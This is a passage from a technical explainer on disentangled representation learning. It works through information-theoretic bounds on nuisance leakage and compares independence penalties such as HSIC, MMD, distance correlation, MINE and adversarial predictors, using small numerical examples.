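| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Positions and hues, changed in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

With crops alone, the encoder kept the background colour, which a crop barely alters, but lost the class, even though the class is also content (chance level is 0.14 for seven classes). Adding colour distortion made the class recoverable again. However, the position of the spotlight, a nuisance when the task is to name the object, could then be read almost perfectly from the representation, because neither edit moves the spotlight. Moving it in the renderer removed most of this information. The guarantee therefore covers only nuisances that vary within pairs, and editing a finished image cannot vary all of them.

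### A limit on information

Compression needs no pairs. If the task block has room only for the label, it has no room for the nuisance. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, make this exact. They define a nuisance as any variable that affects the image x and is independent of the label y. A representation is sufficient if it says as much about the label as the image does, I(z_t; y) = I(x; y). For a sufficient representation, they prove that

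I(z_t; n) ≤ I(z_t; x) − I(x; y).

The bound follows from a chain of standard steps:

I(z_t; x) ≥ I(z_t; (y, n))
= I(z_t; n) + I(z_t; y | n)
≥ I(z_t; n) + I(z_t; y)
= I(z_t; n) + I(x; y).

The encoder receives only the image, so z_t cannot share more information with the label and nuisance than with the image. The second line follows from the chain rule, the third from the independence of y and n, and the fourth from sufficiency.

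Suppose ten digits are equally common and can be read from the image without error. The label then carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If the task block shares 5 bits with the image, it leaks at most 1.68 bits about all nuisances together. This bound guarantees nothing about whether the pen is thin or thick, because thickness carries only one bit. To guarantee a leakage of at most 0.1 bits, the block must share no more than 3.42 bits with the image.

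The bound cannot be improved much in general. Achille and Soatto show that there is always some nuisance for which the leakage falls short of the bound by at most H(y | x), the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the image. In the three-bit example where the task block stored the digit and the thickness, the block shares two bits with the image and the label carries one, so the bound is one bit, which equals the actual leakage.

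Compression also rules out the task block in the XOR example, which leaked nothing about the pen but still changed with it. That block shares two bits with the image, one more than is needed to predict the label. For a sufficient representation, the excess I(z_t; x) − I(x; y) equals I(z_t; x | y), the information the block holds about the image beyond the label. If this is zero, z_t depends on the image only through the label, so redrawing the digit with another pen cannot change z_t as long as the redrawn image is of a kind that occurs in the data. Full compression therefore makes the block invariant to the pen, which is more than Achille and Soatto require, because they use "invariance" to mean zero leakage.

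A small excess gives a weaker guarantee. Pinsker's inequality uses an information gap to bound a difference in probabilities. If the excess is 0.02 bits, then on average over images, the encoder's output distribution for an image differs from the average for its label by at most 0.083 in the probability of any event. Because this bound is an average, a rare nuisance value could still cause a large shift.

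The formula needs both assumptions. Suppose there are two equally common digits and two equally common pens, and the block is not sufficient because it stores the pen instead of the digit. The block shares one bit with the image and the label carries one bit, so the formula gives a bound of zero, but the block leaks one bit. Now suppose the block is sufficient but pen and digit are correlated, as with the thin 1s and thick 7s. A block that stores only the digit then has a bound of zero but leaks 0.53 bits.

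In practice, the difficulty is limiting I(z_t; x). A deterministic encoder with continuous outputs typically shares unlimited information with a continuous image, so the bound is uninformative unless noise or some other restriction limits that information. Achille and Soatto train with the information bottleneck loss, H(y | z) + β I(z; x), in which a small β sets the strength of the penalty on information. They also show that a noisy or narrow layer has the same effect if it preserves the information about the label. For two successive layers z1 and z2, with z2 still sufficient for y, I(z2; n) ≤ I(z1; z2) − I(x; y).

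### Compression within each label

In *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, a preprint that drops both of those assumptions, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) condition on a variable c, which is either the label or a coarser grouping of labels. If, within each value of c, the nuisance reaches the representation only through the image, then

I(z_t; n | c) ≤ I(z_t; x | c).

For the correlated 1s and 7s, with c as the label, both sides of the conditional bound are zero for a block that stores only the digit and 0.47 bits for a block that stores only the pen. The bound therefore separates the two encoders correctly. A limit on I(z_t; x) alone would not, because each block shares exactly one bit with the image. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that encoders with the same total information can differ in how much of it lies within the groups. The total is the sum I(z_t; c) + I(z_t; x |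 c), and limiting it does not determine how it is split between the two terms.

Their training loss therefore penalises the total information and, in a separate term, the information within the groups. This second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's output distribution and a prior that depends on c. It equals I(z_t; x | c) plus the mismatch between that prior and the actual distribution of codes in the group, so it is never smaller than I(z_t; x | c). If c is coarser than the label, the task requires some of the information within a group, and the penalty discourages that as well. Zhang and colleagues present the theorem as a property of the penalty and do not claim that every model trained with it ends up with less nuisance information.

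A penalty can also limit the number of latent variables the task uses, rather than the number of bits. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* proves, for sequences of observations, that such a sparsity penalty separates the task-relevant latents from the irrelevant ones at each time step. The result needs no interventions or parametric model, but it assumes infinite data and a smooth, invertible map from latents to observations.

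### Consistency without restrictiveness

The theorem of Lyu and colleagues guarantees that one block is free of the other block's factors, but it doesn't guarantee the reverse. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines disentanglement as having two properties, consistency and restrictiveness. In terms of the encoder, the task block is consistent if it stays fixed whenever the task factor does. It is restricted to the task factor if changing that factor alone leaves the nuisance block unchanged.

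To define consistency formally, Shu and colleagues draw s once, draw the nuisance twice from its distribution given s, and encode both images. The task block is consistent if

E‖z_t(s, n) − z_t(s, n′)‖² = 0.

This is invariance over the combinations of factors that occur. It does not assume that s and n are independent, and we can check it without labels, using two photographs of each object under different lamps.

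Consistency and restrictiveness do not imply each other. Let s be the task factor and n the nuisance. The encoder z_t = s, z_n = s + n is consistent, because z_t does not depend on n, but it is not restrictive, because changing s also changes z_n. The encoder z_t = s + n, z_n = n is restrictive but not consistent. Both encoders are invertible, so reconstruction does not distinguish between them, but only the first guarantees that a predictor reading z_t is invariant to n.

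Whether a method guarantees consistency or restrictiveness depends on what the paired images have in common. Matching the task blocks of images that share s gives consistency alone, as in the first theorem of Lyu and colleagues. Suppose instead that a hospital has pairs of scans of different patients from the same scanner. By the same theorem with the roles exchanged, matching the nuisance blocks makes z_n a function of the scanner alone. This is restrictiveness, and it does not limit how much information about the scanner z_t contains. Adding diagnostic labels would ensure that z_t contains information about the diagnosis, but z_t could still contain information about the scanner. Shu and colleagues likewise list labelling only the style as supervision that does not guarantee disentanglement.

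Under their rules for combining guarantees, the whole representation is disentangled if each factor's block is consistent with its factor, so pairs of both kinds suffice and no independence penalty is necessary. Consistency also carries over to intersections. Suppose one set of pairs shares digit and slant, and another shares digit and thickness. A method that guarantees consistency for each combination also guarantees it for the digit alone, even though no pair in the data shares only the digit. These rules assume that the image determines every factor exactly.

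### Factors defined by what they change

Matthes and colleagues don't need pairs or labels, because they define factors by their effect on the image. Under their simplest condition, Type D, two factors are mechanistically independent if they never affect the same pixel. Formally, the product of the image's derivatives with respect to the two factors is zero at every pixel. The factors may be correlated, as long as each can vary on its own around any point in their joint range.

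Type D excludes the rotations that statistical independence permits. If s sets the brightness of the left pixel and n that of the right, then after a 45-degree rotation each latent number changes both pixels, so a decoder that satisfies Type D cannot use the rotated numbers.

The theorem also requires each true factor to be irreducible, meaning that it does not split into parts that affect separate pixels. If the learned decoder has as many blocks as there are factors, and its blocks also affect separate pixels, then each block captures one factor, up to the order of the blocks and an invertible change within each. The proof compares the learned decoder with the true one. If a factor were spread over several learned blocks, it would split into parts that affect separate pixels, contradicting irreducibility.

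This argument holds near each point. To extend it to the whole range, Matthes and colleagues require, among other things, that when any one factor is held fixed, a continuous path connects any two possible settings of the others. No such path connects the two car types in the mirrored-angle example, so an encoder could follow a different rule for each.

If there are more factors than blocks, the theorem guarantees only that each factor lies within a single block, and the blocks may group factors in any way. For example, if a page has a digit and two marks in separate corners, a two-block encoder could put the digit and the first mark in one block and the second mark in the other. The first three-bit example has the same fault. To avoid it, a designer would need a block for every nuisance, including any that nobody has listed.

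The condition is also a limit, because it suits scenes made of separate objects, while lighting, scanner and pen all alter the same pixels as the thing to be recognised. Matthes and colleagues relax it in several ways. One version, Type M, lets the affected pixels overlap as long as neither set contains the other, which allows for shadows and partial occlusion. It also requires that the learned decoder have no more nonzero derivatives than the true one, and it restricts how the sets of affected pixels combine. A lamp that brightens the whole picture still violates Type M, because the pixels it affects include all of the object's. For such nuisances, the proof has to come from one of Matthes and colleagues' other conditions (on sparsity or higher derivatives), from the right-angle condition of Simon and colleagues, or from pairs of images in which someone has changed the lamp.

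## How is an independence penalty computed and trained?

An independence penalty is a term added to the training loss that estimates, from a batch of encoded images, how strongly two variables depend on each other. Methods differ in which two variables they compare and how they estimate the dependence, and some estimates can be low even when the dependence is high.

### Why an independent prior is not enough

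A VAE may seem not to need such a penalty, because its loss already pulls the encoder's output towards a prior with independent coordinates. Lopez, Regier and colleagues (2018), in *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, examine when this is sufficient. They look at the aggregated posterior, which is the distribution of latent vectors over the whole data set:

q(z) = E_x[ q(z | x) ].

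Their Proposition 1 is that two latent variables independent under the prior are also independent under q(z), if the data are unlimited and the encoder outputs the model's exact posterior p(z | x). The proof replaces the encoder with the exact posterior, then averages that posterior over all images to get the prior. This last step also requires that the decoder generate images with the same distribution as the data.

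Ordinary encoders fail the condition on the posterior because they output a separate Gaussian for each coordinate, so they cannot represent dependence between coordinates for a given image. Take two independent standard normal latents u and v, and a one-number "image" x = u + v + e, where e is standard normal noise. Once x is known, a large u makes a large v less likely, so the exact posterior has a covariance of −1/3 between them. The posterior means are both x/3, and their covariance over all images is +1/3. These covariances cancel, leaving u and v independent overall. An encoder with separate Gaussians gets the means right but omits the negative covariance, so its samples of u and v have a correlation of 0.4, even with unlimited data and the correct decoder.

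Lopez and colleagues saw the same effect in a larger linear system whose exact posterior they could calculate. A plain VAE produced more dependence between the two groups of latents than the exact posterior did. Of the methods they compared, the VAE with a kernel penalty had the least dependence and the best fit to the data.

A second problem with the example is that the samples of u and v have a correlation of 0.4, but the means are both x/3 and so perfectly correlated. The penalties mostly act on samples, while people who use a trained VAE normally take the mean as the representation. Locatello and colleagues found that, on a data set of coloured shapes, stronger penalties generally reduced the dependence between the coordinates of the samples but increased it between the coordinates of the means. They calculated dependence by fitting Gaussian distributions, which capture only correlation,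 but the average mutual information between coordinates followed largely the same pattern. The follow-up study *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found much higher dependence for the means than for the samples in many models.

Encoder noise can make the penalty on samples low even when the means are dependent. Suppose two coordinates have identical means with a variance of 0.1, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each. The samples have a correlation of 0.1 and share less than 0.01 bits, yet each mean determines the other exactly. An encoder can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking its means relative to the noise. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) also traces the gap between samples and means to a bound that does not depend on how the means are distributed.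 An engineer who wants independence in the predictor's input vector should compute the penalty on that vector.

### One training step

For a two-block encoder with a predictor and a decoder, the loss is

L = L_pred + L_rec + λ D(z_t, z_n),

where D is the estimated dependence and λ sets its weight. At each step, the encoder turns a batch of N images into N pairs (z_t, z_n). The program estimates D from these pairs. It then computes the prediction error from z_t and the reconstruction error from both blocks, adds the three terms, and changes the weights of all the networks a little in the direction that lowers the sum. The penalty's gradient reaches only the encoder, since D does not involve the predictor or the decoder. Methods that estimate D with a network of its own must also update that network.

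The decoder is optional. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) instead train one classifier to predict the label from z_t and another to predict a recorded nuisance from z_n. They add λD to the average of the two classifiers' errors.

The prediction error is a sum of separate scores for each image, but whether a pair (z_t, z_n) raises or lowers D depends on the other pairs in the batch. Strictly, the dependence is a property of the whole data set, which would rule out training in batches, but Tschannen and colleagues note that batch estimates are often good enough. A penalty computed from each batch alone has no parameters to train, but it fails if the batch is too small to show the dependence.

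Theory offers little guidance for choosing the penalty weight λ. The penalty has no effect if λ is too small, but if λ is too large, the encoder can reduce the loss more by discarding useful information than by separating it, since a constant block is independent of everything. Researchers therefore train with several values and compare the results, as Lopez and colleagues did with a grid search.

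### Penalising the nuisance block or the nuisance itself

D can compare the task block z_t with the nuisance block z_n, or with a recorded value n of the nuisance, such as the scanner used for each image. D(z_t, n) targets leakage directly and needs no nuisance block, but it works only for recorded nuisances. If the label and the nuisance are correlated, it also pushes information about the label out of z_t. D(z_t, z_n) needs no record of the nuisance, but it limits leakage only as far as z_n captures the nuisance.

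Some unwanted factors can be removed only if their values are recorded. In *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019) try to remove nuisances without such records, but they state that methods of this kind cannot remove a factor, such as race or gender, that helps predict the target label but is unwanted for other reasons. Without a record of that factor, the method cannot distinguish it from a legitimate predictor.

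Many systems fall between the two. Müller and Berens penalise dependence between blocks, but the recorded nuisance still affects the result because their second classifier trains z_n to predict it. Lopez and colleagues' HSIC-constrained VAE can apply either penalty. It subtracts λ times a kernel measure of dependence from the quantity that a VAE maximises, and the user chooses which latent blocks and recorded variables should be independent. For face images, they made the latent block independent of the recorded direction of the light. For measurements of gene activity in single cells, they made a block for biology independent of a second block, which they trained to explain five recorded indicators of measurement quality. They could not require independence from the indicators directly, because the indicators are strongly correlated with the biology.

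### HSIC by hand

The measure in that framework is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two values are. For every pair of images i and j in the batch, let k_ij be the similarity of their task blocks and l_ij the similarity of their nuisance blocks. If the blocks are independent, pairs with similar task blocks are no more likely than others to have similar nuisance blocks. The estimate is

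HSIC = (1/N²) Σ_ij k_ij l_ij + (1/N⁴) (Σ_ij k_ij)(Σ_ij l_ij) − (2/N³) Σ_i (Σ_j k_ij)(Σ_j l_ij).

The penalty can be worked through with four samples. Suppose the task block takes the values u = (0, 0, 1, 1), and two values have similarity 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. In one case, the nuisance block v is a copy of u. In the other, v = (0, 1, 0, 1), so every combination of u and v occurs once and the two are independent.

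| | v = (0, 0, 1, 1) | v = (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of k_ij l_ij | 8/16 = 0.50 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| Average of k_ij times average of l_ij | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| The term with the minus sign | −(2/64) × 16 = −0.50 | −(2/64) × 16 = −0.50 |
| HSIC | 0.25 | 0 |

Only the first row differs between the two cases, because it alone depends on how the values of u and v are matched up. In the copy, each of the eight similar pairs in u is also a similar pair in v. In the independent case, only the four pairs of a sample with itself are similar in both. (The formula in the 2019 paper by Jaiswal and colleagues has a plus sign before the last term, which is a misprint. It would give 1.25 and 1 here, so even independent blocks would get a large penalty.)

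For continuous blocks, HSIC usually uses the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), with γ set from the median distance between samples. With unlimited data, HSIC with this kernel is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. The calculation uses all N² pairs of samples in a batch of N, so doubling the batch quadruples the computation. When Lopez and colleagues trained on a small data set of faces, training took three minutes with the penalty and two without it. The estimate's bias shrinks like 1/N. A version called dHSIC handles d variables at once, but its error grows with d, so it does not suit large numbers of variables.

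The kernel determines which kinds of dependence HSIC detects. In *Independence Promoted Graph Disentangled Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) estimate HSIC as tr(KRSR)/(N − 1)², where K and S are the similarity matrices and R subtracts the average from each row and column. This is the formula above, except that it divides by (N − 1)² instead of N². But they use the inner product as their kernel, which reduces HSIC to a sum of squared covariances, so it cannot detect nonlinear dependence, as they acknowledge.

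Their choice of samples is a bigger problem. They work on networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other, and represent each item by several short vectors. To compute the penalty between two of an item's vectors, they treat each pair of matching coordinates as a sample, but each sample should come from a different item. Suppose one vector is (a, a, −a, −a) and the other is (a, −a, a, −a), with a = ½ for some items and −½ for the rest. The covariance over coordinates is zero for every item, so the penalty is zero even though each vector determines the other.

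An encoder can also lower HSIC by changing the scale of a block. Suppose v is a copy of u, but the encoder writes u as 0 and 0.1 instead of 0 and 1. With a fixed Gaussian kernel (γ = 1) for u, the two values have a similarity of 0.99. HSIC drops from 0.25 under the equality kernel to 0.0025, but the blocks still share one bit, and the predictor can undo the change by multiplying u by ten. A VAE's prior discourages such shrinking, though not completely. A deterministic encoder has no prior, so the program should rescale the blocks or reset γ for each batch.

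### Matching groups, and a mistaken shortcut

If the nuisance is a category, such as one of five scanners, there is a more direct approach, which is to make the distribution of z_t the same for every scanner. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b),

where a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ from Q. It compares the similarity within each distribution with the similarity between them. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only if P and Q are equal.

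The Variational Fair Autoencoder (Louizos et al., 2016) gives the nuisance to the decoder as a separate input, so z does not have to encode it. Tschannen and colleagues explain that z can still reveal the nuisance if z holds information about a label correlated with it. The method therefore also penalizes the MMD between the latent distribution for one reference group and that for each of the other groups.

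Lopez and colleagues prove that this penalty is a special case of HSIC. If the kernel for the nuisance is equality, HSIC reduces to

HSIC(z_t, n) = Σ_g p_g² MMD²(P_g, P),

where p_g is the share of images in group g, P_g is the distribution of z_t in that group, and P is its distribution over all images. For two groups this equals 2 p₀² p₁² MMD²(P₀, P₁). (The last line of their proof leaves out the factor 2.) In the four-sample example, let u be the nuisance and v the task block. If v copies u, the two groups have a squared MMD of 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, and the formula gives 2 × 1/16 × 2 = 0.25, as before. In the independent case the groups have the same distribution and both measures are zero.

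HSIC's weighting factor, 2 p₀² p₁², is 0.125 if one scanner took half of the images. If it took 1% of them, the factor is about 0.0002, some 640 times smaller, so HSIC hardly penalises a z_t that singles out the rare scanner. The Variational Fair Autoencoder gives every group the same weight, but it needs groups, so a continuous nuisance such as the angle of a lamp has to be divided into ranges, whereas HSIC can use the angle itself. Sorting each batch into groups also made it slower, taking ten minutes on the faces compared with three for HSIC.

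MMD is a valid penalty here because it compares the same block across groups. Müller and Berens compute the MMD between the distributions of z_t and z_n, and present this as a way to encourage independence between the two blocks. But this MMD does not depend on which z_t is paired with which z_n. In both four-sample cases, u and v each consist of two zeros and two ones, so the MMD between them is zero whether v copies u or is independent of it. (The unbiased estimator that Müller and Berens use gives −1/3 in both cases.) Conversely, two independent blocks with different distributions get a positive penalty. The penalty pushes the blocks towards the same distribution, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. In their experiments, it separated the blocks poorly.

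A correct version would use MMD to compare the distribution of the actual pairs (z_t, z_n) with the distribution of pairs whose z_t and z_n come from different images. If the MMD's kernel is the product of a kernel on z_t and a kernel on z_n, the squared MMD equals HSIC.

### Distance correlation

Distance correlation replaces similarities with distances and needs no kernel. Let a_ij be the Euclidean distance between the task blocks of images i and j. Subtract the averages of row i and column j, add back the average of the whole table, and call the result A_ij. Do the same for the nuisance blocks to get B_ij. Then

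dCov²(z_t, z_n) = (1/N²) Σ_ij A_ij B_ij,

dCor(z_t, z_n) = dCov(z_t, z_n) / √( dCov(z_t, z_t) · dCov(z_n, z_n) ).

The result lies between 0 and 1, and with unlimited data it is zero only if the variables are independent. For the four samples, dCor is 1 if v copies u and 0 if v is independent of u. The squared distance covariance is 0.25 in the first case and 0 in the second. These values equal those of HSIC because the distance between two bits is one minus their equality, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they differ.

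Dividing by the two square roots removes the dependence on scale, so shrinking a block does not lower the penalty. The division fails if a block becomes constant, because the formula is then 0/0. The amount of computation again grows with N².

Müller, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models*, used distance correlation to separate patient attributes from the camera in photographs of the retina. They chose it because it is quick to evaluate, needs no kernel and detects nonlinear dependence. In small two-dimensional tests with a nonlinear relationship, minimising distance correlation had an effect, but minimising linear measures did not. For more than two blocks, they average the distance correlation over all pairs. This takes little compute, but pairwise independence does not imply joint independence. In the XOR example, s, n and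 s XOR n are pairwise independent, yet any two of them determine the third.

### Total correlation and trained estimators

Mutual information itself would be the natural penalty, and its version for many variables is total correlation:

TC(z) = Σ_j H(z_j) − H(z) = KL( q(z) ‖ Π_j q(z_j) ).

The penalty is zero exactly when all coordinates are independent. If it is applied to the task and nuisance blocks instead of single coordinates, it equals their mutual information, I(z_t; z_n). Applying it to every coordinate also penalises dependence within the task block, even though that dependence does not harm a predictor.

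Total correlation is already part of the VAE loss. The average divergence from the prior splits into three terms,

E_x[ KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) ] = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ_j KL( q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j) ).

β-VAE multiplies the left side by a number above one. This strengthens the pressure towards independence, but it also penalises I(x; z), the information z carries about the image, and so makes reconstructions worse. The later FactorVAE and β-TCVAE increase only the weight of TC(z).

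Total correlation is hard to calculate because, as *Information Dropout* (2016) points out, it requires the distribution of z over the whole data set, which has no simple formula. β-TCVAE approximates this distribution from the images in the batch, and its estimate is biased unless the batch is the whole data set. FactorVAE instead trains a classifier to distinguish real latent vectors from shuffled ones. This method can be applied to two blocks by pairing each z_t with the z_n of another image, which breaks any dependence between them. If the classifier sees equally many real and shuffled pairs and gives a pair the probability S of being real, then S/(1 − S) estimates the ratio of the real pairs' density to the shuffled pairs' density. The average of log S/(1 − S) over the real pairs estimates the mutual information between z_t and z_n. If the classifier cannot tell the two kinds of pair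 apart, S is ½ everywhere and the estimate is zero.

Such ratios become unstable when some real pairs almost never occur among the shuffled ones. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026), which applies VAEs to models from statistical physics, avoids this by comparing the real samples with an equal mixture of real and independent ones, so the ratio can never exceed two. The paper uses the estimate to evaluate trained models, not as a penalty, so the network that estimates the ratio can be fully trained while the model being evaluated stays fixed.

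A penalty has to follow an encoder that changes at every step. The mutual information neural estimator, or MINE, trains a network T that assigns a number to each pair of blocks. For any T,

I(z_t; z_n) ≥ E_real[ T ] − log E_shuffled[ e^T ].

Training adjusts T to maximize the right side and adjusts the encoder to minimize it. The right side is a lower bound, so it can be small either because the blocks share little information or because T is poor.

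Suppose both blocks hold the same fair bit, and so share one bit of information. Let T be 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones. Real pairs are always equal and shuffled pairs are equal half the time, so the bound is 1 − ln((e + 1)/2) = 0.38 nats, or 0.55 bits. Further training of T would raise it to one bit. If the encoder instead swaps 0 and 1 in the nuisance block, real pairs are never equal, and the same T gives −0.62 nats. The encoder has lowered its penalty by one nat without removing any information. T must then learn the new relationship, and the encoder can swap the values again.

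For this reason, the paper on retinal images by Müller and colleagues calls lower bounds unsuitable for minimising mutual information. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024) does use MINE, but trains the estimator much more often than the encoder. The encoder trains on one batch, and the estimator then trains on as many further batches as it takes to complete a pass through the data. With about 15,600 training digits and 900 in a batch, that is around 17 estimator updates for each encoder update. MINE did well in that benchmark, so the lag is avoidable, but training takes much longer. Even with frequent updates, the lower bound guarantees nothing, since T may be unable to represent the dependence at all.

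### Adversarial predictors

An adversary is a network that tries to predict the nuisance from the task block while the encoder tries to make it fail. The encoder and the predictor minimise

L_pred − λ L_adv,

where L_adv is the adversary's average error, −log of the probability it gives to the correct nuisance. The adversary minimises L_adv. Both can train in a single pass with a gradient reversal layer, placed between encoder and adversary. The layer leaves the task block unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so that the same update improves the adversary and pushes the encoder in the opposite direction.

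This too is a penalty on a lower bound of mutual information, because

I(z_t; n) ≥ H(n) − L_adv.

The two sides are equal only if the adversary's probabilities are exactly right. A linear adversary that reads two bits a and b cannot detect a nuisance equal to a XOR b, so the encoder can leave the nuisance in those bits without a penalty.

The encoder can also lower its loss by making the adversary worse than chance. If the adversary has learned that 1 means a thick stroke, the encoder can swap the codes for thick and thin, which makes every prediction wrong even though z_t still reveals the thickness. Tschannen and colleagues describe Fader Networks, a method for editing attributes of faces, as giving the encoder its lowest loss when the adversary assigns a high probability to the wrong attribute. Training is meant to reach a balance in which the adversary can do no better than chance, but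 it may circle around that balance without settling.

An adversarial network can also be trained to predict each block from the other, as in the 2018 method by Jaiswal and colleagues. A network that predicts continuous values by minimising squared error learns at best the average of the target for each input. If z_n equals z_t multiplied by a random sign, its average is zero for every value of z_t, so the network learns to predict zero and misses the dependence, even though z_t determines the size of z_n exactly. Kernel measures and distance correlation detect this dependence.

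### Covariances and Gaussian matching

The cheapest penalties use only covariances. DIP-VAE adds

λ Σ_{j≠k} Cov(z_j, z_k)² + λ′ Σ_j (Var(z_j) − 1)²

to the VAE loss. The cost grows in proportion to the batch size and with the square of the number of coordinates. With two blocks, it would be enough to penalise covariances between a coordinate of z_t and one of z_n. Such a penalty misses nonlinear dependence. If z_t is standard normal and z_n = z_t², the covariance is zero, although z_t determines z_n.

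DIP-VAE has two versions. Version I uses the covariances of the encoder's means, and version II uses those of its samples. The encoder's noise is independent across coordinates, so it adds to the variances but not to the covariances. The term with j ≠ k is therefore the same in both versions, and the difference lies in the variances. Version I keeps the variance of each mean near one, so the encoder can reduce a covariance only by making the means less correlated. In version II the noise can supply the variance, so the encoder can instead reduce a covariance by shrinking its means. This may explain why version I, which had consistently low correlation between the means, was the only exception to the pattern that Locatello and colleagues found. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, version II seemed to produce uncorrelated means on some data sets but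 failed to on others.

Another option is to match the whole distribution q(z) to a standard normal distribution, using either MMD or a classifier trained to distinguish latent vectors from normal samples. Here MMD does enforce independence, because the target distribution has independent coordinates. According to Tschannen and colleagues, MMD works particularly well with this target and needs roughly as many samples as there are dimensions. Matching restricts the encoder more than independence requires, since it also fixes the shape of each coordinate's distribution. It still allows the rotations of Gaussian factors described earlier.

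### A complete objective

The 2019 method by Jaiswal and colleagues combines prediction, reconstruction, compression and independence. In the notation used here, the encoder maximises

J = α I(z_t; y) + I(x; (z_t, z_n)) − λ I(z_t; x) − γ I(z_t; z_n),

where y is the label.

The first term rewards the task block z_t for carrying information about the label y. Training maximises the average of log p(y | z_t), the predictor's log-probability for the correct label, which is a lower bound on that information up to a constant. A lower bound is safe here because the encoder is trained to increase the information. The second term rewards the two blocks for jointly describing the image, and it is replaced in the same way by the decoder's log p(x | z_t, z_n).

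The third term limits how much the task block holds about the image. Because a deterministic encoder would make this information unlimited, the method adds noise of an unusual kind:

z_t = f(x) + S(x) ε.

The networks f and S both read the image. The noise ε comes from encoding other random images with the same formula, each with its own noise from further images, and so on. As a result, ε has the same distribution as z_t. The entropy of z_t for a given image is then the entropy of ε plus log |det S(x)|, while its entropy over all images equals that of ε. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

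I(z_t; x) = −E log |det S(x)|.

For example, if S halves the noise in every coordinate, each coordinate carries one bit. The formula is exact for an infinite chain of images, but Jaiswal and colleagues cut the chain off at the batch size in their code.

The fourth term is the independence penalty, for which they tried two versions. One replaces I(z_t; z_n) with HSIC, so that the program maximises

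α E log p(y | z_t) + E log p(x | z_t, z_n) + λ E log |det S_t(x)| − γ HSIC(z_t, z_n),

where S_t is the noise scale of the task block. The other version uses the identity

I(z_t; z_n) = I(z_t; x) + I(z_n; x) − I(x; (z_t, z_n)),

which holds if the blocks receive separate noise. The information that the blocks share is what they hold about the image separately, minus what they hold together. Substituting this into J gives

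α E log p(y | z_t) + (1 + γ) E log p(x | z_t, z_n) + (λ + γ) E log |det S_t(x)| + γ E log |det S_n(x)|.

The program therefore compresses both blocks, the task block more strongly, and gives extra weight to reconstructing the image. This version has an advantage over MINE that the paper does not mention, because errors in the decoder exaggerate the dependence between the blocks rather than hide it. A poor decoder underestimates the information that the blocks hold together. The identity subtracts this quantity, so the estimate of I(z_t; z_n) comes out too high.

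Jaiswal and colleagues set α to 1 and chose λ and γ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They also relate the new objective to their 2018 method, in which corrupting the decoder's copy of the task block acts as an indirect form of the compression term.

The three-bit example shows what each term contributes. The image holds three bits of information about the digit s, which is the label, and the nuisances n1 and n2. Every encoder in the table predicts the label perfectly and allows a perfect reconstruction.

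| z_t | z_n | I(z_t; x) | I(z_t; z_n) | J in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | n1, n2 | 1 | 0 | α + 3 − λ |
| s, n1 | n2 | 2 | 0 | α + 3 − 2λ |
| s, n1, n2 | constant | 3 | 0 | α + 3 − 3λ |
| s | s, n1, n2 | 1 | 1 | α + 3 − λ − γ |

The disentangled encoder in the first row has the highest value. Without the compression term (λ = 0), the encoders in the next two rows would tie with it, although both leak the nuisance. The independence term lowers the value only in the last row, where z_n contains a copy of the digit and the task block is already invariant.

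In this example, the compression term keeps the nuisance away from the predictor, and the independence term keeps the digit out of the nuisance block. This is consistent with the experiments, where a version with only prediction and compression already reduced a probe for the recorded nuisances to chance. Independence may still help a network find a good solution during training, and the versions that included it usually predicted the label somewhat better. But the objective favors the first row over the second by only λ per bit, and the largest λ that Jaiswal and colleagues tried was 0.1.

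## What happens when task and nuisance are correlated in the training data?

When the task and nuisance factors are correlated in the training data, even a task block that stores only the task factor contains information about the nuisance. A penalty that removes this information also removes information about the label, and if the correlation is strong, the predictor can then do little better than guess. The remedies either require a weaker kind of independence or change the data.

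The earlier data set had equally many 1s and 7s, with thin strokes in 90% of the 1s and thick strokes in 90% of the 7s. Here, both shares are 95%. The digit is s, with s = 0 for a 1 and s = 1 for a 7, and the stroke thickness is n, with n = 0 for thin and n = 1 for thick. Then s and n agree in 95% of the images, and the label is y = s.

Take the perfectly disentangled task block, z_t = s. Anyone who knows z_t can guess the pen and be right 95% of the time. The uncertainty that remains about the pen is

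H(n | z_t) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.29 bits,

so the leakage is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, although changing the pen never changes z_t.

### What zero leakage costs

Now suppose that training removes all of this leakage. The predictor sees only z_t, so its answers are also independent of the pen, and it answers "7" for the same share q of thin and thick digits. Among the thick digits 95% are 7s, so the predictor misses at least a share 0.95 − q. Among the thin digits only 5% are 7s, so it wrongly answers "7" for at least a share q − 0.05. Adding the error rates of the two groups gives

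e_thin + e_thick ≥ (q − 0.05) + (0.95 − q) = 0.90.

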